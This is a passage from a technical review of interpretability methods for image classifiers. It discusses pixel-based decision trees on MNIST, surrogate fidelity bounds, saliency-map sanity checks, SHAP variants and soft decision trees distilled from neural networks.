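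Single-pixel tests do better than the weighted sum here, even though they are poorly suited to images. A chain of three tests, each requiring one of the top pixels to be brighter than 0.3, accepts the faint nine and rejects the broken one. Like the weighted sum, the chain also fails when the nine moves down a row.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali name their split between 4s and 9s after a horizontal stroke at the top. That name is safer than "closed" because it doesn't imply that the ink has no gaps or belongs to a loop. But most 7s have that stroke too, so the name has to include the condition "among the images that reach this split".

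### Checking a reading by editing images

Blacking out the three highest-weighted pixels only confirms that the split uses them. To test whether the pixel group represents a concept, someone who hasn't seen the weights has to identify the corresponding part of the image by eye and edit it.

For example, a volunteer could draw a closing stroke on 100 fours and erase the top stroke of 100 nines. If most of the images change sides at the split, the part matters. The volunteer should then make changes that leave the part intact, such as moving the digit, making the pen thicker or fainter, or adding a mark elsewhere. These images should stay on the same side of the split. This second test is easy to skip, but only it would reveal the trouble with shifts and faint ink.

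MNIST digits are centred by their centre of mass, so adding a stroke to an image changes where the digit should sit. Suppose a four has 100 units of ink and the new stroke adds 10 units, 8 rows above the centre of mass. The centre of mass moves up by 80/110, or about 0.7 of a row, and recentring the image would move the whole digit down by the same amount. The experimenter has to decide whether to recentre, which could change the result for a narrow pixel group. An edited image may also take a different branch higher in the tree and never reach the split being checked, so it's best to compute that split's sum directly and run the whole tree separately to see how the prediction changes.

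*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) discusses more general problems with deletion for neural networks. It is unclear how to delete one concept completely without affecting others, and the edited image may be so unrealistic that a network's output for it means very little. Unrealistic images are less of a problem for an oblique split, because its sum changes in a simple and predictable way. The difficulty of deleting only one concept applies in full to photographs, where a black rectangle over a cat's ear adds a new object to the picture. On MNIST, erasing a stroke leaves a normal image because black is blank paper.

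### Asking people to name the group

If one researcher names a pixel group, the name may reflect what they already know about fours and nines. A fairer check would show ten people the weight map and 20 images from each side of the split, without the class labels, and have each person independently write a phrase for the pixel group.

The experimenter can compare the phrases by giving each one to a new person, who uses it to sort 100 other images that reached the split. This is more useful than comparing them word by word, since their wording will differ. If "closed at the top" and "bar across the top" both reproduce the split's decisions for 95 images, they describe the split equally well on this dataset. To find out which is better in general, the experimenter has to include awkward images, such as nines with a gap in the top stroke.

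It would also help to mix in a few fake maps made by blurring random weights. If people's names for the fake maps sort images as well as their names for the real ones, the names are worthless. Kumar and Ahuja apply the same idea to measures of how faithfully concepts explain a network, making an explanation more and more random and checking whether its score falls. Of the measures they compared, only their own passed.

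### Rules over patches

Some researchers write rules in units larger than single pixels so that they do not have to interpret pixels one at a time. Most of these rules explain a trained network, so researchers usually judge them by their fidelity to that network.

In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) combine pixels with small square patches. They first train a small network on every patch of 7 by 7 pixels and its position in the image. For each of the 484 patches in an MNIST image, this network estimates how likely the patch is to come from each digit from 0 to 9. A second, larger network classifies the image from its pixels and all these probabilities. An algorithm then extracts rules that describe the second network's decisions. Each condition in a rule compares one pixel or one patch probability with a threshold.

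They tested the method on MNIST, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and on FER2013, a set of greyscale faces that they divided into happy and not happy (with patches of 8 by 8 pixels for the faces):

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FER2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the network | 99.61% | 92.65% | 92.46% |
| Number of rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
| Average conditions per rule | 3.18 | 3.98 | 3.75 |
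| Average training images per rule | 473 | 6.2 | 23.4 |
| Fidelity on test images | 99.05% | 76.55% | 91.49% |
| Test accuracy of the rules | 98.82% | 72.79% | 86.21% |
| Test images that match no rule | 2.13% | 24.42% | 16.01% |

The reported fidelity of 76.55% for CIFAR-10 is too high because Boutay and colleagues count the rules as agreeing with the network on the 24.42% of images that match no rule. Without those images, the agreement is (76.55 − 24.42) / 75.58, or about 69%. The same correction changes the MNIST fidelity by almost nothing.

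Boutay and colleagues attribute the differences in the number of rules mainly to alignment. The digits and faces are usually centred and similar in size, while a cat in CIFAR-10 can appear at any position, scale and angle. The datasets also differ in colour, background and other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment. Still, one rule for roughly every two training photographs is close to memorising them, even with units much richer than pixels.

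The MNIST rules are easier to interpret than a weight map in some respects. One rule for 9 requires three patches around the loop that look like parts of a 9, and a patch at the bottom that doesn't look like part of an 8. Without the last condition, an 8 could satisfy the rule. Another rule for 9 uses a patch at the top right to exclude 4s. One rule for 0 covers 3,362 training images of various shapes, all of which are 0s.

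A patch probability can tolerate small differences in a stroke that would change a single pixel, and it doesn't require anyone to annotate parts. But "looks like part of a 9" doesn't name a part, and its meaning depends on a patch network that identifies the digit correctly only 51% of the time. The patches also stay at fixed positions, so the images still have to be aligned. These conditions can mislead a reader who takes them literally. For example, one rule for trucks requires a patch with a certain probability of "frog", apparently because of the brown, grey and blue at the front of the truck.

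*From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) describes a classifier that selects meaningful regions separately for each image and uses only those for its prediction. This avoids the assumption that an object is always in the same place. However, because the regions vary between images, there is no fixed group of pixels to use in a rule for the whole dataset.

### Regions tied to a network's neurons

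*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called VisionLogic. It turns each neuron in a network's last layer before the output into a predicate, a condition that is true if the neuron's output passes a threshold.

To find out what a predicate refers to, Geng and colleagues fill a region of the image with random noise and see whether the predicate becomes false. They shrink the region as far as possible, then check that the predicate is true when everything outside the region is noise. Annotators look at the regions found in many images and name what they have in common, such as "bird's beak". This is similar to the editing check for pixel groups, but Geng and colleagues give no figure for how often the annotators agreed on a name.

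Some predicates meet the conditions for a concept better than any pixel group could. A predicate for a fox's ears stayed true when the researchers moved the ears elsewhere in the image, but one for a squirrel's tail became false when they moved the tail. Another responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular, so neither name is right for it.

On the varied photographs of ImageNet, the rules agreed with the networks on 62% to 72% of images, depending on the network. The rules for ResNet classified 57.83% of the images correctly, compared with 80.86% for ResNet. For ResNet, an explanation of one image used about nine predicates on average, but an explanation of a whole class used 567, which is too many for a person to take in even if every predicate had a perfect name.

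### Rules over parts and objects

Annotated parts solve the problem of position. If people have marked the head in every photograph of a bird, a rule can refer to the head wherever it appears in the image.

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) reduces the work of labeling parts by hand. In two datasets, one of birds and one of cars, people marked the parts in only 15% of the images. A program then transferred the labels to other images by matching each image to a similar annotated one. In a test on 158 categories with known parts, the transferred labels were right for 84.28% of image segments on average.

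Next, they search each image for small sets of segments that keep the network's score for the class above 90% of its original value when everything else is blurred. Replacing the segments with their part names gives rules such as "head, wing and beak", and the program selects rules until they cover all the training images. Some rules describe relations, such as "head above body". Unlike the toy split, such a relation remains true when the whole bird moves.

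Rathore and Tadepalli warn that their rules can't replace the network because the same rule may apply to several classes. For example, many species have a head, a wing and a beak. By contrast, a pixel group in a tree separates the classes at its split but often has no clear name.

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, use annotated objects in scenes and require 95% of the original score. They also produce ordered lists of rules, each covering every class, in which the first matching rule determines the class. These lists agreed with the networks on 74% to 76% of images of ten kinds of scene, and on 50% to 53% of images in a dataset of objects with annotated parts.

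The rules for "bedroom" are easy to read, but that doesn't guarantee they are sensible. A bed is enough for the classification in 26% of the images, and a wall and a bed together are enough in another 25%. In 4% of the images, a wall alone is enough, which hardly anyone would call a good reason to classify a room as a bedroom.

Blurring is a crude edit. When Vasu and colleagues blurred every object named in an image's explanations, one network's average score for the scene fell to 11% of its original value, but another's fell only to 31%. The second network was evidently using something the explanations left out. The researchers plan to remove objects realistically instead of blurring them, since blurred images may be unlike anything in the training data.

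### Trees over named concepts

The method in this group most similar to a pixel tree splits on named concepts. In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) trained a separate detector for each concept on the internal outputs of a ResNet50 network. They then fitted an ordinary decision tree to the network's predictions, using the detectors' yes-or-no outputs as features. On photographs of flowers, dogs, cars and people, a tree with at most five levels of tests gave the same prediction as the network for 91.34% of images. The tree predicts a car if the image has a wheel, and a person if it has an eyebrow but no wheel.

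Here each split needs to test only one feature, such as "wheel", because a trained detector has already combined thousands of pixels across many possible positions. To train the detectors, Chyung and colleagues needed a collection of more than 60,000 images with 1,189 labelled concepts, only about 200 of which had enough examples. They kept every detector with an accuracy of at least 75%. A split named "wheel" may therefore be wrong about wheels in up to a quarter of cases, and readers can't tell this from the name.

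Kumar and Ahuja object that such labels are costly and subjective, and that a fixed list of concepts can miss what the network uses. A fixed list can also miss features of a dataset. Someone listing the parts of handwritten digits would probably include loops, stems and crossbars but forget pen thickness. A pixel tree can use pen thickness even if nobody thought of it, but a person still has to recognise it in the weights.

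## Whether the rules describe the data or the classifier

Even if people agree that a pixel group in a tree represents the stroke across the top of a 9, and every editing test supports them, they still don't know whether a particular neural network depends on that stroke to tell 9s from 4s. If the tree's makers trained it on the dataset's labels, they never ran the network, so the network could not have affected the rules.

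### What goes into a label-trained tree

A tree learner such as CART or TAO starts from the training images $X$, their labels $y$ and some settings $s$, such as the penalty and the starting tree. If $A$ is the learner, a label-trained tree is

$$T = A(X, y, s)$$

The classifier $h$ is not an input to the tree's training, so replacing $h$ with a different classifier and repeating the training with the same images, labels and settings gives the same tree.

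The objection shows that $T$ doesn't explain $h$ only if classifiers can arrive at the same labels in different ways. On the 5 by 5 pixel grid, the nine has ink in the middle of the top row and the four has ink in the top corners. Suppose classifier P adds up the middle three pixels of that row and classifier Q checks only its corners. Both label the two digits correctly. A tree with weights on the middle three pixels describes P accurately but not Q, and its makers can't tell from the labels which classifier they have.

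A defender of the tree should dispute this premise. If there were only one good way to tell the digits apart, every accurate classifier would use it, and a careful study of the data would explain them all. How serious the objection is therefore depends on how many different good ways there are to tell the digits apart, which is an empirical question.

In the original method for neurons, Hada and colleagues also trained their trees on the true labels, but the inputs were the network's neuron outputs $F(x)$, so a different network would have given a different tree. When pixels replace the neurons, the only remaining connection to the network is that its predictions on the training images were nearly identical to the labels, as their footnote states.

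### Scrambling the classifier's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test of whether an explanation depends on the classifier at all. They computed saliency maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers and computed the maps again. For Inception v3, which classifies photographs, they randomized the weights one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. They ran the same test on smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

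Maps based on plain gradients changed when the researchers scrambled the network, as they should. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Some other maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized several blocks, although the signs of the pixel values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that fail with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in any photograph without using a network. An edge detector's output can also look like a good explanation, because people expect a bird classifier to find its evidence along the bird's outlines.

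A label-trained tree fails this test by construction, because scrambling the network doesn't change $X$, $y$ or $s$, so the tree stays exactly the same. Guided Backpropagation also failed the test in experiments.

The same researchers also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it fitted more than 95% of them, and compared its saliency maps with those of a normally trained network. A tree trained on the labels would pass this test easily, because no pixel helps predict a shuffled label, and TAO with a reasonably strong penalty would probably remove most of the tree.

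So the tree depends on how the labels relate to the images but not on the classifier, as a description of a dataset should. Adebayo and colleagues recommend rejecting a method only if its output stays the same under a change that matters for the task. Scrambling a network's weights matters for debugging the network but not for studying handwriting.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes their test, reporting that its results depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on purpose-built images that contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape. This criticism doesn't apply to a label-trained tree, because the tree's formula leaves out the classifier whatever the images are. Such a tree could still seem to respond to the classifier on the purpose-built images. One network learned to name the digit and another to name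 the shape, so their label-trained trees would differ because the labels differ, but every network that names the digit would get the same tree.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a wider family of such errors. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. One error the paper lists is measuring one thing and making a claim about another, such as finding that a concept can be decoded from a network and reporting that the network computes it. Presenting a label-trained tree as an explanation of a network is an error of this kind, because the tree shows which pixels go with which label, while the claim is about which pixels the network uses.

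### When the predictions equal the labels

The obvious remedy is to replace the labels with the classifier's predictions. If $h(X)$ is the list of predicted labels for the training images, the prediction-trained tree is

$$T_h = A(X, h(X), s)$$

The classifier is now among the inputs, but only through this list. If it labels every training image correctly, then $h(X) = y$ and

$$T_h = A(X, h(X), s) = A(X, y, s) = T$$

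If a classifier fits the training images perfectly, the tree trained on its predictions is identical to the tree trained on the labels, provided the learner is deterministic or the user fixes its random seed. All classifiers that fit the training images perfectly, such as P and Q, therefore get the same tree.

Large networks often fit their training labels almost perfectly. The networks in the shuffled-label experiment learned more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which had nothing to do with the images. Replacing the training labels with the predictions of Hada and colleagues' VGG16 network would have changed only about 32 of the 16,000 labels.

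If the classifier makes a few mistakes on the training images, the two trees may differ, but the difference may not reflect how the classifier works. Suppose the two neighbouring pixels led to different decisions for only ten of the 1,000 images at a node, and the left pixel was correct on six and the right pixel on four. If the classifier mislabels two of those six, the count becomes four to six, and the tree tests the right pixel instead, even though the classifier may have used neither pixel. A fair comparison would also include trees trained after changing the same number of labels at random. If those trees differ just as much from the label-trained tree, the change reflects the tree learner's sensitivity to label changes and not the classifier.

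A prediction-trained tree does pass the test with scrambled weights. A scrambled network labels most images wrongly, so the list $h(X)$ changes and the tree changes with it. But the test compares a working network with a broken one, which is much easier than distinguishing two working networks that use different pixels. (Training on the classifier's probabilities, on extra images that it labels, or on its neurons gives the learner more information about it.)

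### How much agreement the error rates guarantee

People usually defend a surrogate by reporting its fidelity. For accurate models, most of that agreement is guaranteed in advance.

Let $e_T$ be the tree's error rate, $e_h$ the classifier's error rate, and $D$ the share of images on which they disagree, all measured on the same images. An image has only one true label, so whenever the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong. $D$ therefore can't exceed $e_T + e_h$. On the other hand, they always disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If the tree makes more mistakes than the classifier, the classifier can share at most $e_h$ of them, which leaves at least $e_T - e_h$ that belong to the tree alone. The same argument works with the roles reversed, so

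$$|e_T - e_h| \;\leq\; D \;\leq\; e_T + e_h$$

and fidelity is $1 - D$.

Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, the tree gets 500 wrong (5%) and the classifier gets 100 wrong (1%). If the classifier's mistakes are all among the tree's and have the same wrong labels, the two disagree on 400 images, and fidelity is 96%. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 600, and fidelity is 94%. Fidelity must therefore be between 94% and 96%, whatever pixels either model uses, so reporting that the tree reproduces 95% of the classifier's decisions adds almost nothing to the two error rates.

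The range is even narrower for the most accurate networks. The TAO tree with 37 splits has a test error of 5.69%, and the best MNIST network mentioned earlier has an error of 0.13%, so the tree's fidelity to that network must lie between 94.18% and 94.44%. The same bounds apply to every other classifier with a 0.13% error on those images. The range is much wider for weaker classifiers, so a measured value would be informative for them. The VGG16 network had a test error of 6.79% and the tree that Hada and colleagues chose had 7.90%, so the fidelity could be anywhere from 85.31% to 98.89%.

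A tree can have high fidelity to a classifier that uses none of the tree's pixels. Suppose the tree uses 200 of the 784 pixels, and someone trains a new network whose input always has those 200 pixels blacked out. Neighbouring pixels show much of the same strokes, so the new network might still have an error of only 1%. The tree's fidelity to this network would then again be between 94% and 96%, although no pixel in the tree's rules can affect the network's output.

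Fidelity contains information about the classifier only on the images the classifier mislabels. On the rest, the tree agrees with the classifier exactly when the tree is correct, so fidelity there is just the tree's accuracy. It would be more useful to report how many of the classifier's 100 mistakes the tree reproduces with the same wrong digit, and to compare that with the number for a tree trained on the labels. Even unrelated models should share some mistakes, because a few digits are so badly written that almost any model gets them wrong.

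Measures computed within the leaves have the same weakness. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure how often a classifier gives the same label to two random images with the same explanation. When the explanation is a leaf of a tree, this score is 1 minus the average Gini impurity of the classifier's predictions in each leaf, weighted by the leaf's share of the images. If the classifier labels 95% of the images in a leaf as 9 and the rest as 4, that leaf scores $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. The score depends only on the predictions, so P and Q would score the same whenever they label the images alike.

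The score also depends on the test images. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations leave out marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. P and Q can disagree only on images with ink in both the corners and the middle of the top row, or in neither place. If the test set has no such images, any score computed on it will be the same for both classifiers.

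Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe fidelity more strictly, as how well an explanation captures the model's true decision-making process. They also warn that researchers use the same terms for different quantities. Agreement on predicted labels is one of the easiest quantities to compute, but a reader who takes 95% fidelity in the stricter sense will believe much more about the classifier than label agreement supports.

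### Models that use different pixels

Whether the rules describe the data or the classifier matters mainly because accurate classifiers do not all rely on the same pixels. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, compared three classifiers trained on the same 20,000 MNIST images. On 5,000 test images, accuracy was 0.80 for an ordinary decision tree, 0.96 for XGBoost and 0.98 for a convolutional network. The researchers then used SHAP to give each pixel a share of each prediction and averaged the sizes of these shares.

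The most useful pixels differed among the three classifiers. The pixel rankings differed even between XGBoost and the network, which have errors of about 4% and 2% and so must give the same label to at least 94% of the test images.

Comparing the top pixels doesn't show how different XGBoost's and the network's methods are. Both models' SHAP values are spread almost evenly over the pixels, so small differences can determine which pixels rank highest. Two models could also detect the same stroke through neighbouring pixels and have no top pixels in common. Comparing the total SHAP share of each 4-by-4 block of pixels would better test whether the models use different parts of a digit.

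Lin and Fukuyama also ran the analysis on artificial data with ten features, two of which largely determined the class. All three kinds of model ranked those two highest. On medical records of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, the models agreed that a clinical rating of dementia was the most influential of 39 features, but disagreed about which came next. The models thus agreed on features that had no good substitute, whereas other pixels can nearly always substitute for any single pixel in a handwritten digit.

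When the researchers plotted the images by their SHAP values, XGBoost's values formed a separate cluster for each digit. The convolutional network's values separated only 5, 7, 8 and 9 and left the other digits mixed together, even though the network was the most accurate of the three. Lin and Fukuyama attribute this to the way such networks detect curves and edges wherever they occur, which can be on different pixels in different images. If they are right, the network and a pixel tree differ in more than which pixels they use, because a rule about fixed positions can't express what the network detects.

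In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap more directly in language models. They asked eleven models yes-or-no questions about short texts, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's preference for "yes" changed. They compared models by squared correlation, which is 1 when one model's values perfectly predict the other's. For a typical pair of models, it was 0.718 for the preferences and 0.451 for the effects of removing a sentence.

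The models agreed on answers partly because both got them right. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all the questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split by which answer was correct. This resembles the bound for trees, where two accurate models agree because both agree with the truth. However, this correction also narrowed the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons, and the gap reversed for questions that both models answered correctly. Chlenski and colleagues therefore give better evidence that raw agreement on answers is inflated than that models with the same answers have unrelated reasons.

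### What a faithful surrogate can miss

A tree can also match a classifier closely and still reveal little about why the classifier is good. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the linear surrogate matched the network closely but predicted the true costs worse than a linear model trained directly on them. The network predicted costs better than both linear models, and its advantage came from the part of its behaviour that the surrogate couldn't reproduce.

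A surrogate's usefulness can change even when its match to the network does not. On California house prices, the linear surrogate matched the network about equally well, at about 0.65, for homes in the middle of the income range and for those in the top tenth. Its typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 lower in the top tenth. The network, trained only on the middle range, predicted poorly in the top tenth, and the surrogate happened to do less badly there.

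These were linear models of quantities, not trees for images, but the bound gives a similar result for digits. If the tree's error is 5% and the classifier's is 1%, the classifier is right and the tree wrong on at least 400 of 10,000 images. At the highest possible fidelity, those are the only images on which they disagree. The 96% on which they agree includes the easy digits that almost any method would get right. Someone who wants to know why the network does better than a simple tree has to study the other 4%, where the tree's rules give the wrong answer.

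### True to the model or true to the data

The choice between explaining a model and explaining its data also arises without a surrogate model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines this choice for SHAP, which has two versions. Both measure how much a model's output changes when a feature's value becomes known. The interventional version changes that feature without changing the others. The observational version also accounts for what the feature reveals about the others in real data.

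In a linear model, a feature with zero weight gets no credit from the interventional version. Suppose a model uses only one pixel, and its neighbour has the same brightness in every image. The interventional version gives all the credit to the pixel the model uses. The observational version gives half to each, because knowing either one tells you the output.

Chen and colleagues show this with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, while the observational version gave it some because it is correlated with features in the model. That credit is false as a description of the model's arithmetic, but it might help someone notice that a model depends indirectly on a characteristic its makers deliberately excluded.

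They argue that the right version depends on the purpose, and they tested one purpose of each kind. For loans, they took a model that predicts default and set each applicant's features to average values one at a time, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. A rejected applicant needs to know which features the model uses, because changing a feature that only correlates with those won't alter the decision.

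For biology, they simulated a patient's response to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes and tried to recover the 40. They trained a lasso model, which penalizes absolute weights in the same way as a sparse oblique tree. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest, and a biologist doesn't care which one it picks. Because of this tendency, the observational ranking found more of the right genes.

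TAO's penalty leaves out pixels for the same reason that genes were left out in the gene experiment, so a sparse tree isn't fully true to the data even when its makers train it on the labels and claim nothing about any network. Its weight map describes the tree exactly but omits some pixels that are related to the labels. Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement by changing the penalty instead of the explanation. They used the Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on squared weights to encourage correlated features to share weight. Fitting it took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours. One could make the same change at each node of a pixel tree, though the pixel groups would be larger.

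Other researchers still use the distinction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for instance, compares the two versions of SHAP on four prediction tasks from US census data. But a tree trained on labels is further from any classifier than either version of SHAP, because both versions start from a trained model and would change if that model were replaced. In Chen and colleagues' terms, such a tree is true to the data only in a looser sense.

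### Cues that a classifier could use

The objection does not apply to work that aims only to describe the data. This was the stated aim of Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán, and of the corresponding part of *Approaches to Interpret Deep Neural Networks*. A tree that changed with every network would be worse for this purpose, because the handwriting in MNIST is the same whichever network someone trains on it.

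Such a description can also be useful to people who care about classifiers. Suppose half of the 7s in a new collection of digits come from a scanner that leaves a bright dot in the top left corner, and no other image has the dot. A label-trained tree would very likely test that pixel, since it identifies thousands of 7s without a mistake. A person who saw one coloured pixel in a corner where nobody writes would quickly suspect the scanner, and could remove the dots before training any network.

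The tree shows that any classifier trained on these images could use the dot, and would do well on test images from the same scanners if it did. It doesn't show whether a given network does so. Half of the 7s have no dot, so the network has to learn the shape of a 7 anyway, and it may then recognize the 7s with a dot by their shape too.

A cue that doesn't appear in the tree may still affect the network's output. The penalty may have removed the cue because another pixel gave the same information, or no fixed pixel may be able to represent it. For example, if the scanner left its dot in a different place each time, a convolutional network could learn to detect the dot anywhere, but no single pixel would predict the label well.

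### Showing that a classifier uses a cue

To find out whether a network uses the dot, researchers could add it to 1,000 images of digits other than 7 and count how many the network now labels 7. They should also test the same dot in another corner, since any strange mark might disturb the network. If the network labels 1% of the original images as 7, 2% of those with a dot in the wrong corner and 40% of those with a dot in the top left, it uses the cue. The tree has supplied a good hypothesis, but the evidence for it comes from the network's outputs.

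A negative result is harder to interpret. Erasing the dot from a 7 may leave the prediction unchanged because the shape is enough on its own, even if the dot would have been too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and treats it as a major reason why incompatible explanations of the same network can all pass causal tests. Adding the dot to badly written digits that could be a 7 or a 1 helps, because a little extra evidence may decide their label.

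One formal version of the question is how little evidence is enough to settle a prediction. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, use abductive explanations for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. An abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed.

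In the toy split between fours and nines, the nine's three top pixels have brightness 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, and their total must be at least 1.5 for the image to be classified as a nine. Any two of these pixels reach that total even if the third is black, but no single pixel does. The nine therefore has three correct abductive explanations, each with two pixels. Even when we know a classifier completely, there may be no single correct answer to which pixels it used.

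For a linear classifier like this split, a computer can find such a set quickly by removing one input at a time and checking the worst case for the rest. The worst case is much harder to compute for a deep network, which is one reason Cavalcante and Rocha chose a kind of network that is linear in its inputs.

A tree is most strongly linked to a classifier when the two make the same prediction on every possible input. Vidal and Ferry contrast this with fidelity measured on a sample, and describe a method that turns a random forest or a boosted collection of trees into a single tree with identical predictions. The rules of that tree also hold for the original model on edited images, such as a 4 with a dot in the corner. A surrogate that agrees with a network on 96% of ordinary test images could still get the network's prediction wrong on every dotted 4. However, exact equality takes a lot of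 computation, and even checking whether a given tree always agrees with a given collection of trees is NP-hard.

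## Ways to tie the tree to the classifier

Training a tree on a classifier's predictions often gives the same tree as training it on the labels. The learner gets only the predicted classes from the classifier, and an accurate classifier's predictions are almost identical to the labels. Researchers have therefore tried giving the learner more information, such as the classifier's probabilities, its outputs for new inputs or the values of its neurons.

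### Fitting the probabilities

A network usually computes a probability for every class and returns the most probable one. Suppose it labels two images 9, the first with a probability of 0.99 and the second with 0.70, and most of the remaining 0.30 goes to 4. The network distinguishes the second image from a 4 much less clearly, but a list of labels omits this difference.

Probabilities can distinguish classifiers that give the same labels. Suppose classifier P adds up the pixel values in the middle of the top row, and classifier Q checks only the corners. P might give a nine with a faint top stroke a probability of 0.6 and one with a bold stroke 0.9, while Q gives both 0.99. Testing the top stroke would then help a tree fit P's probabilities.

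Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, fit a tree to such probabilities. Their tree is soft, like the hyperplane trees of Bertsimas and colleagues. The share of an image that goes right at node $i$ is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the weighted sum is 0, half goes each way. If the sum is 2 and $\beta = 1$, 88% goes right, and with $\beta = 5$ almost everything does, so a larger $\beta$ makes the test more like an ordinary yes-or-no split. The share of the image that reaches leaf $\ell$, written $P^{\ell}(x)$, is the product of the shares along the path to that leaf. Each leaf has a list of class probabilities $Q^{\ell}$ that is the same for every image.

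If $T_k$ is the target probability of class $k$, the loss for one image is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k$$

This loss is the cross-entropy between the target and each leaf's prediction, weighted by the probability that the image reaches that leaf, which matches Frosst and Hinton's description in words. Their printed formula also takes the logarithm of a sum that is never positive, which is undefined and presumably a slip. Every part of the loss changes smoothly with the weights, so they can train the whole tree by gradient descent, like a neural network.

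Soft targets can change which leaf fits an image best. Suppose one leaf gives 9 a probability of 0.9 and 4 a probability of 0.1, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. If an ambiguous image of a 9 has the hard target "9", the first leaf has the lower loss, 0.11 against 0.36. If the target is instead 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 4, the second leaf has the lower loss, 0.61 against 0.76.

Frosst and Hinton also had to add a penalty that pushes each node to send about half of its images each way, because otherwise some nodes sent nearly everything down one branch and stopped learning. The penalty halves with each level of depth, so it's strongest at the root. The root's pixel weights therefore partly reflect the penalty, not just the data and the network.

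On MNIST, Frosst and Hinton trained a soft tree of depth 8 on a mixture of the true labels and a convolutional network's predictions. The tree got 96.76% of test images right, compared with at most 94.45% when trained on the true labels alone. This closed about half the gap to the network's accuracy of 99.21%. The same method raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% on positions from the game Connect Four and from 78.0% to 81.0% on measurements of printed letters.

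The gain on MNIST doesn't show that the tree uses the same cues as the network. The tree's agreement with the network must have risen too, because the error rates alone limit it to at most 95.24% before the change and at least 95.97% after. But the tree could have made both gains using quite different pixels. A faint top stroke usually comes with a faint stem, since the same pen drew both, so a tree could reproduce P's probabilities by testing the stem. Frosst and Hinton write that the tree mimics the network's input-output function "but works in a completely different way", and they intend people to use the tree instead of the network. They draw a conclusion about the game, not the network, from the root of the Connect Four tree, which separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

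Soft targets also don't always help a surrogate agree with its model. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* compares logistic regression surrogates fitted to a small network's labels with ones fitted to its probabilities, on artificial data with two features. Near the points to be explained, the average squared disagreement with the network was 0.1094 for labels and 0.1093 for probabilities. Logistic regression may have been too simple to use the extra information in the probabilities, so a tree might still have benefited from it.

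### Reading a soft tree

Frosst and Hinton take their prediction from the single leaf that the image reaches with the highest probability. The explanation is then the list of weight maps on the path to that leaf, eight of them in a tree of depth 8. Averaging over all leaves is slightly more accurate, but it makes every prediction depend on all 255 weight maps.

Even the single path can be misleading. Suppose the root sends 55% of an image right, where the next node splits it evenly between two leaves, giving each 27.5%. The other 45% goes left, where the next node sends 90% of it to one leaf, giving that leaf 40.5%. The prediction comes from that leaf, although the root sent more of the image right. A larger $\beta$ makes such cases rarer.

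Some of the maps are still easy to read. Frosst and Hinton show a tree of depth 4 in which one node separates only 3s from 8s, and its weights highlight the two places where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán are less optimistic and call soft trees black boxes, because classifying any image uses every weight. They add that replacing the soft tests with yes-or-no tests after training lowers accuracy considerably. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reports that a soft tree with 64 leaves came close to a neural network's accuracy on a maintenance problem but was hardly any easier to interpret. People still use soft trees, and in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, Shamir (2025) published an implementation in which each node also receives the outputs of its parent and grandparent. A node's weight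 map alone therefore no longer describes its test.

### Asking the classifier about new images

P and Q give the same labels to every normal four and nine, but they disagree on an image whose whole top row is bright. P returns "nine" because the middle is bright, and Q returns "four" because the corners are. The dataset may not contain such an image, but anyone who can run the classifier can make one.

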